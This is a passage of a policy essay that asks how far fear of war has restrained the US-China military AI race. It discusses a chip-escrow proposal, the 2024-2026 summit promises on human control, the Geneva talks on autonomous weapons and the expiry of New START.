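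Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in escrow, where a third party holds them as security for a promise. The United States would put a large number of chips in a country over which it had little control. Americans could keep using them remotely, so the United States would lose fairly little while it kept its word. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

Suppose the United States could gain 100 by using its advantage against China, but would lose chips abroad worth 60 to it. It would still gain 40 overall, so China would have no reason to believe its promise of restraint. If it put twice as many chips abroad, it would stand to lose 120, and aggression would leave it worse off. But AI could make dominance far more valuable. If the gain rose to 1,000, a loss of 120 would do little to deter aggression.

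The United States might also try to take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on China, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once. A suitable host would also be hard to find, because it would have to be willing to defy the United States, and the United States would have to trust it with some of its most valuable technology.

The signal could still help without being completely convincing. For China's fear to come true, a decisive advantage would have to be possible, the United States would have to get one, and it would have to use that advantage to threaten China's survival. If China put the chance of each at 70 percent, given that the earlier ones happened, the overall danger would be about 34 percent. Suppose China would attack if the danger were above 30 percent. Chips in escrow would then prevent an attack even if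 they only lowered the last estimate from 70 to 60 percent, because the overall danger would fall to about 29 percent.

Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the United States and China have made each other much less demanding promises. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan recalls in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Neither country can check whether the other is keeping this promise without seeing the other's nuclear command systems, which are among each country's most closely guarded secrets. The promise also leaves both free to use AI to detect attacks or advise the people who make the decision. Perry World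 House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally renounced it.

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both governments endorsed "strategic stability". But Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the meeting and found that the two governments meant different things by the term.

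They agreed on more practical steps when Xi visited Washington that September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a new term for artificial intelligence in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence. The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

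Lonergan calls these steps confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and help rivals communicate and avoid escalating by accident. She does not regard them as arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI and include no way to verify or enforce compliance. The 1963 hotline was a similar step.

An incident channel helps only if someone knows an incident has occurred. When American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship that spring, officials would have had no reason to use a channel for AI incidents until they found the chatbot's error. The channel could still have helped if the boarding had gone ahead and Washington had needed to explain it.

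Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go much further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

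Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. An officer might count as "involved" because she approves each strike, or because she switched on the system that morning. Without a definition, both governments could keep the promise and still let AI choose targets.

### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

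After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, but that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

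China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. The Geneva Protocol similarly banned the use of gas but not its development, and fear of retaliation helped to enforce it. But the victims of an autonomous drone could not easily tell whether a person had approved the attack, so they might not know when the other side had broken the ban.

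The Geneva decision is weak evidence that the great powers fear war with each other. Much of the pressure for rules comes from smaller countries and campaign groups, which worry about harm to civilians and about who would be responsible for unlawful killings.

### New START and the race to field weapons

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Perry World House says that Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up were key obstacles to extending the limits. The United States had less reason to accept limits that did not bind China.

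Perry World House finds that nuclear powers are responding to the growing danger by investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. The United States is expanding its missile defences, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal. In these cases, fear of war seems to encourage governments to arm.

The United States is also preparing to use more autonomous weapons. A Pentagon memo of 30 November, which Vincent reported, set a target of 1 October 2027 for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. The memo came ten days after Bessent described the understanding reached in Shenzhen. That understanding evidently did not slow the Pentagon down, though the plan doesn't necessarily break it, because people can still supervise autonomous weapons.

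Bad relations do not rule out new limits. An article in War on the Rocks argues that states have agreed on arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that changes at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make a deal possible because they leave rivals less certain of what to expect.

Perry World House sees more promise in agreements about AI in nuclear forces than in many other areas. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so rules would not go out of date as fast as people fear. Standards for commercial AI are also partly public, so governments could refer to them without revealing military secrets. This makes rules easier to write, but governments would still need a way to check whether a secret military system followed them.

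### How much of this is fear of war?

The 2024 promise and the work on crisis communications are the best evidence that fear of war has influenced the two governments. In a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, China warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalate conflicts. But the promise and the crisis communications work are meant to prevent an accidental war, and they allow both countries to keep building weapons.

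The incident channel has other plausible explanations. American officials proposed it for AI-related national security incidents, which could include an AI system that its operators can't control or a terrorist attack planned with AI. Governments would have reason to warn each other about such incidents even with no danger of war between them. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power.

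According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in the AI race. They have an obvious reason to say this, but it could be partly true. Both governments also wanted trade deals and successful summits, and a promise to keep talking about AI required little of them.

Reuters reported the planned AI talks on 21 July, two months before CNN revealed how close American forces had come to boarding the Chinese ship. Public alarm about that episode therefore can't explain why the governments decided to talk. But American officials may have known about the episode since the spring, so the timing doesn't settle whether it influenced the decision.

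The United States and China may fear war and still see no safe way to check each other's AI, so the lack of limits doesn't prove that they are unafraid. But difficulty with verification is not the whole explanation, because the United States and Russia let New START expire despite decades of experience in checking limits on nuclear missiles. How much the United States and China have sacrificed for their promises is a better guide to how far fear of war has restrained the race. A government determined to race could have made all the promises of 2024 and 2026 without changing its plans. Neither country has given up a military AI system it wanted, opened a military AI project to inspectors or put anything valuable in escrow.
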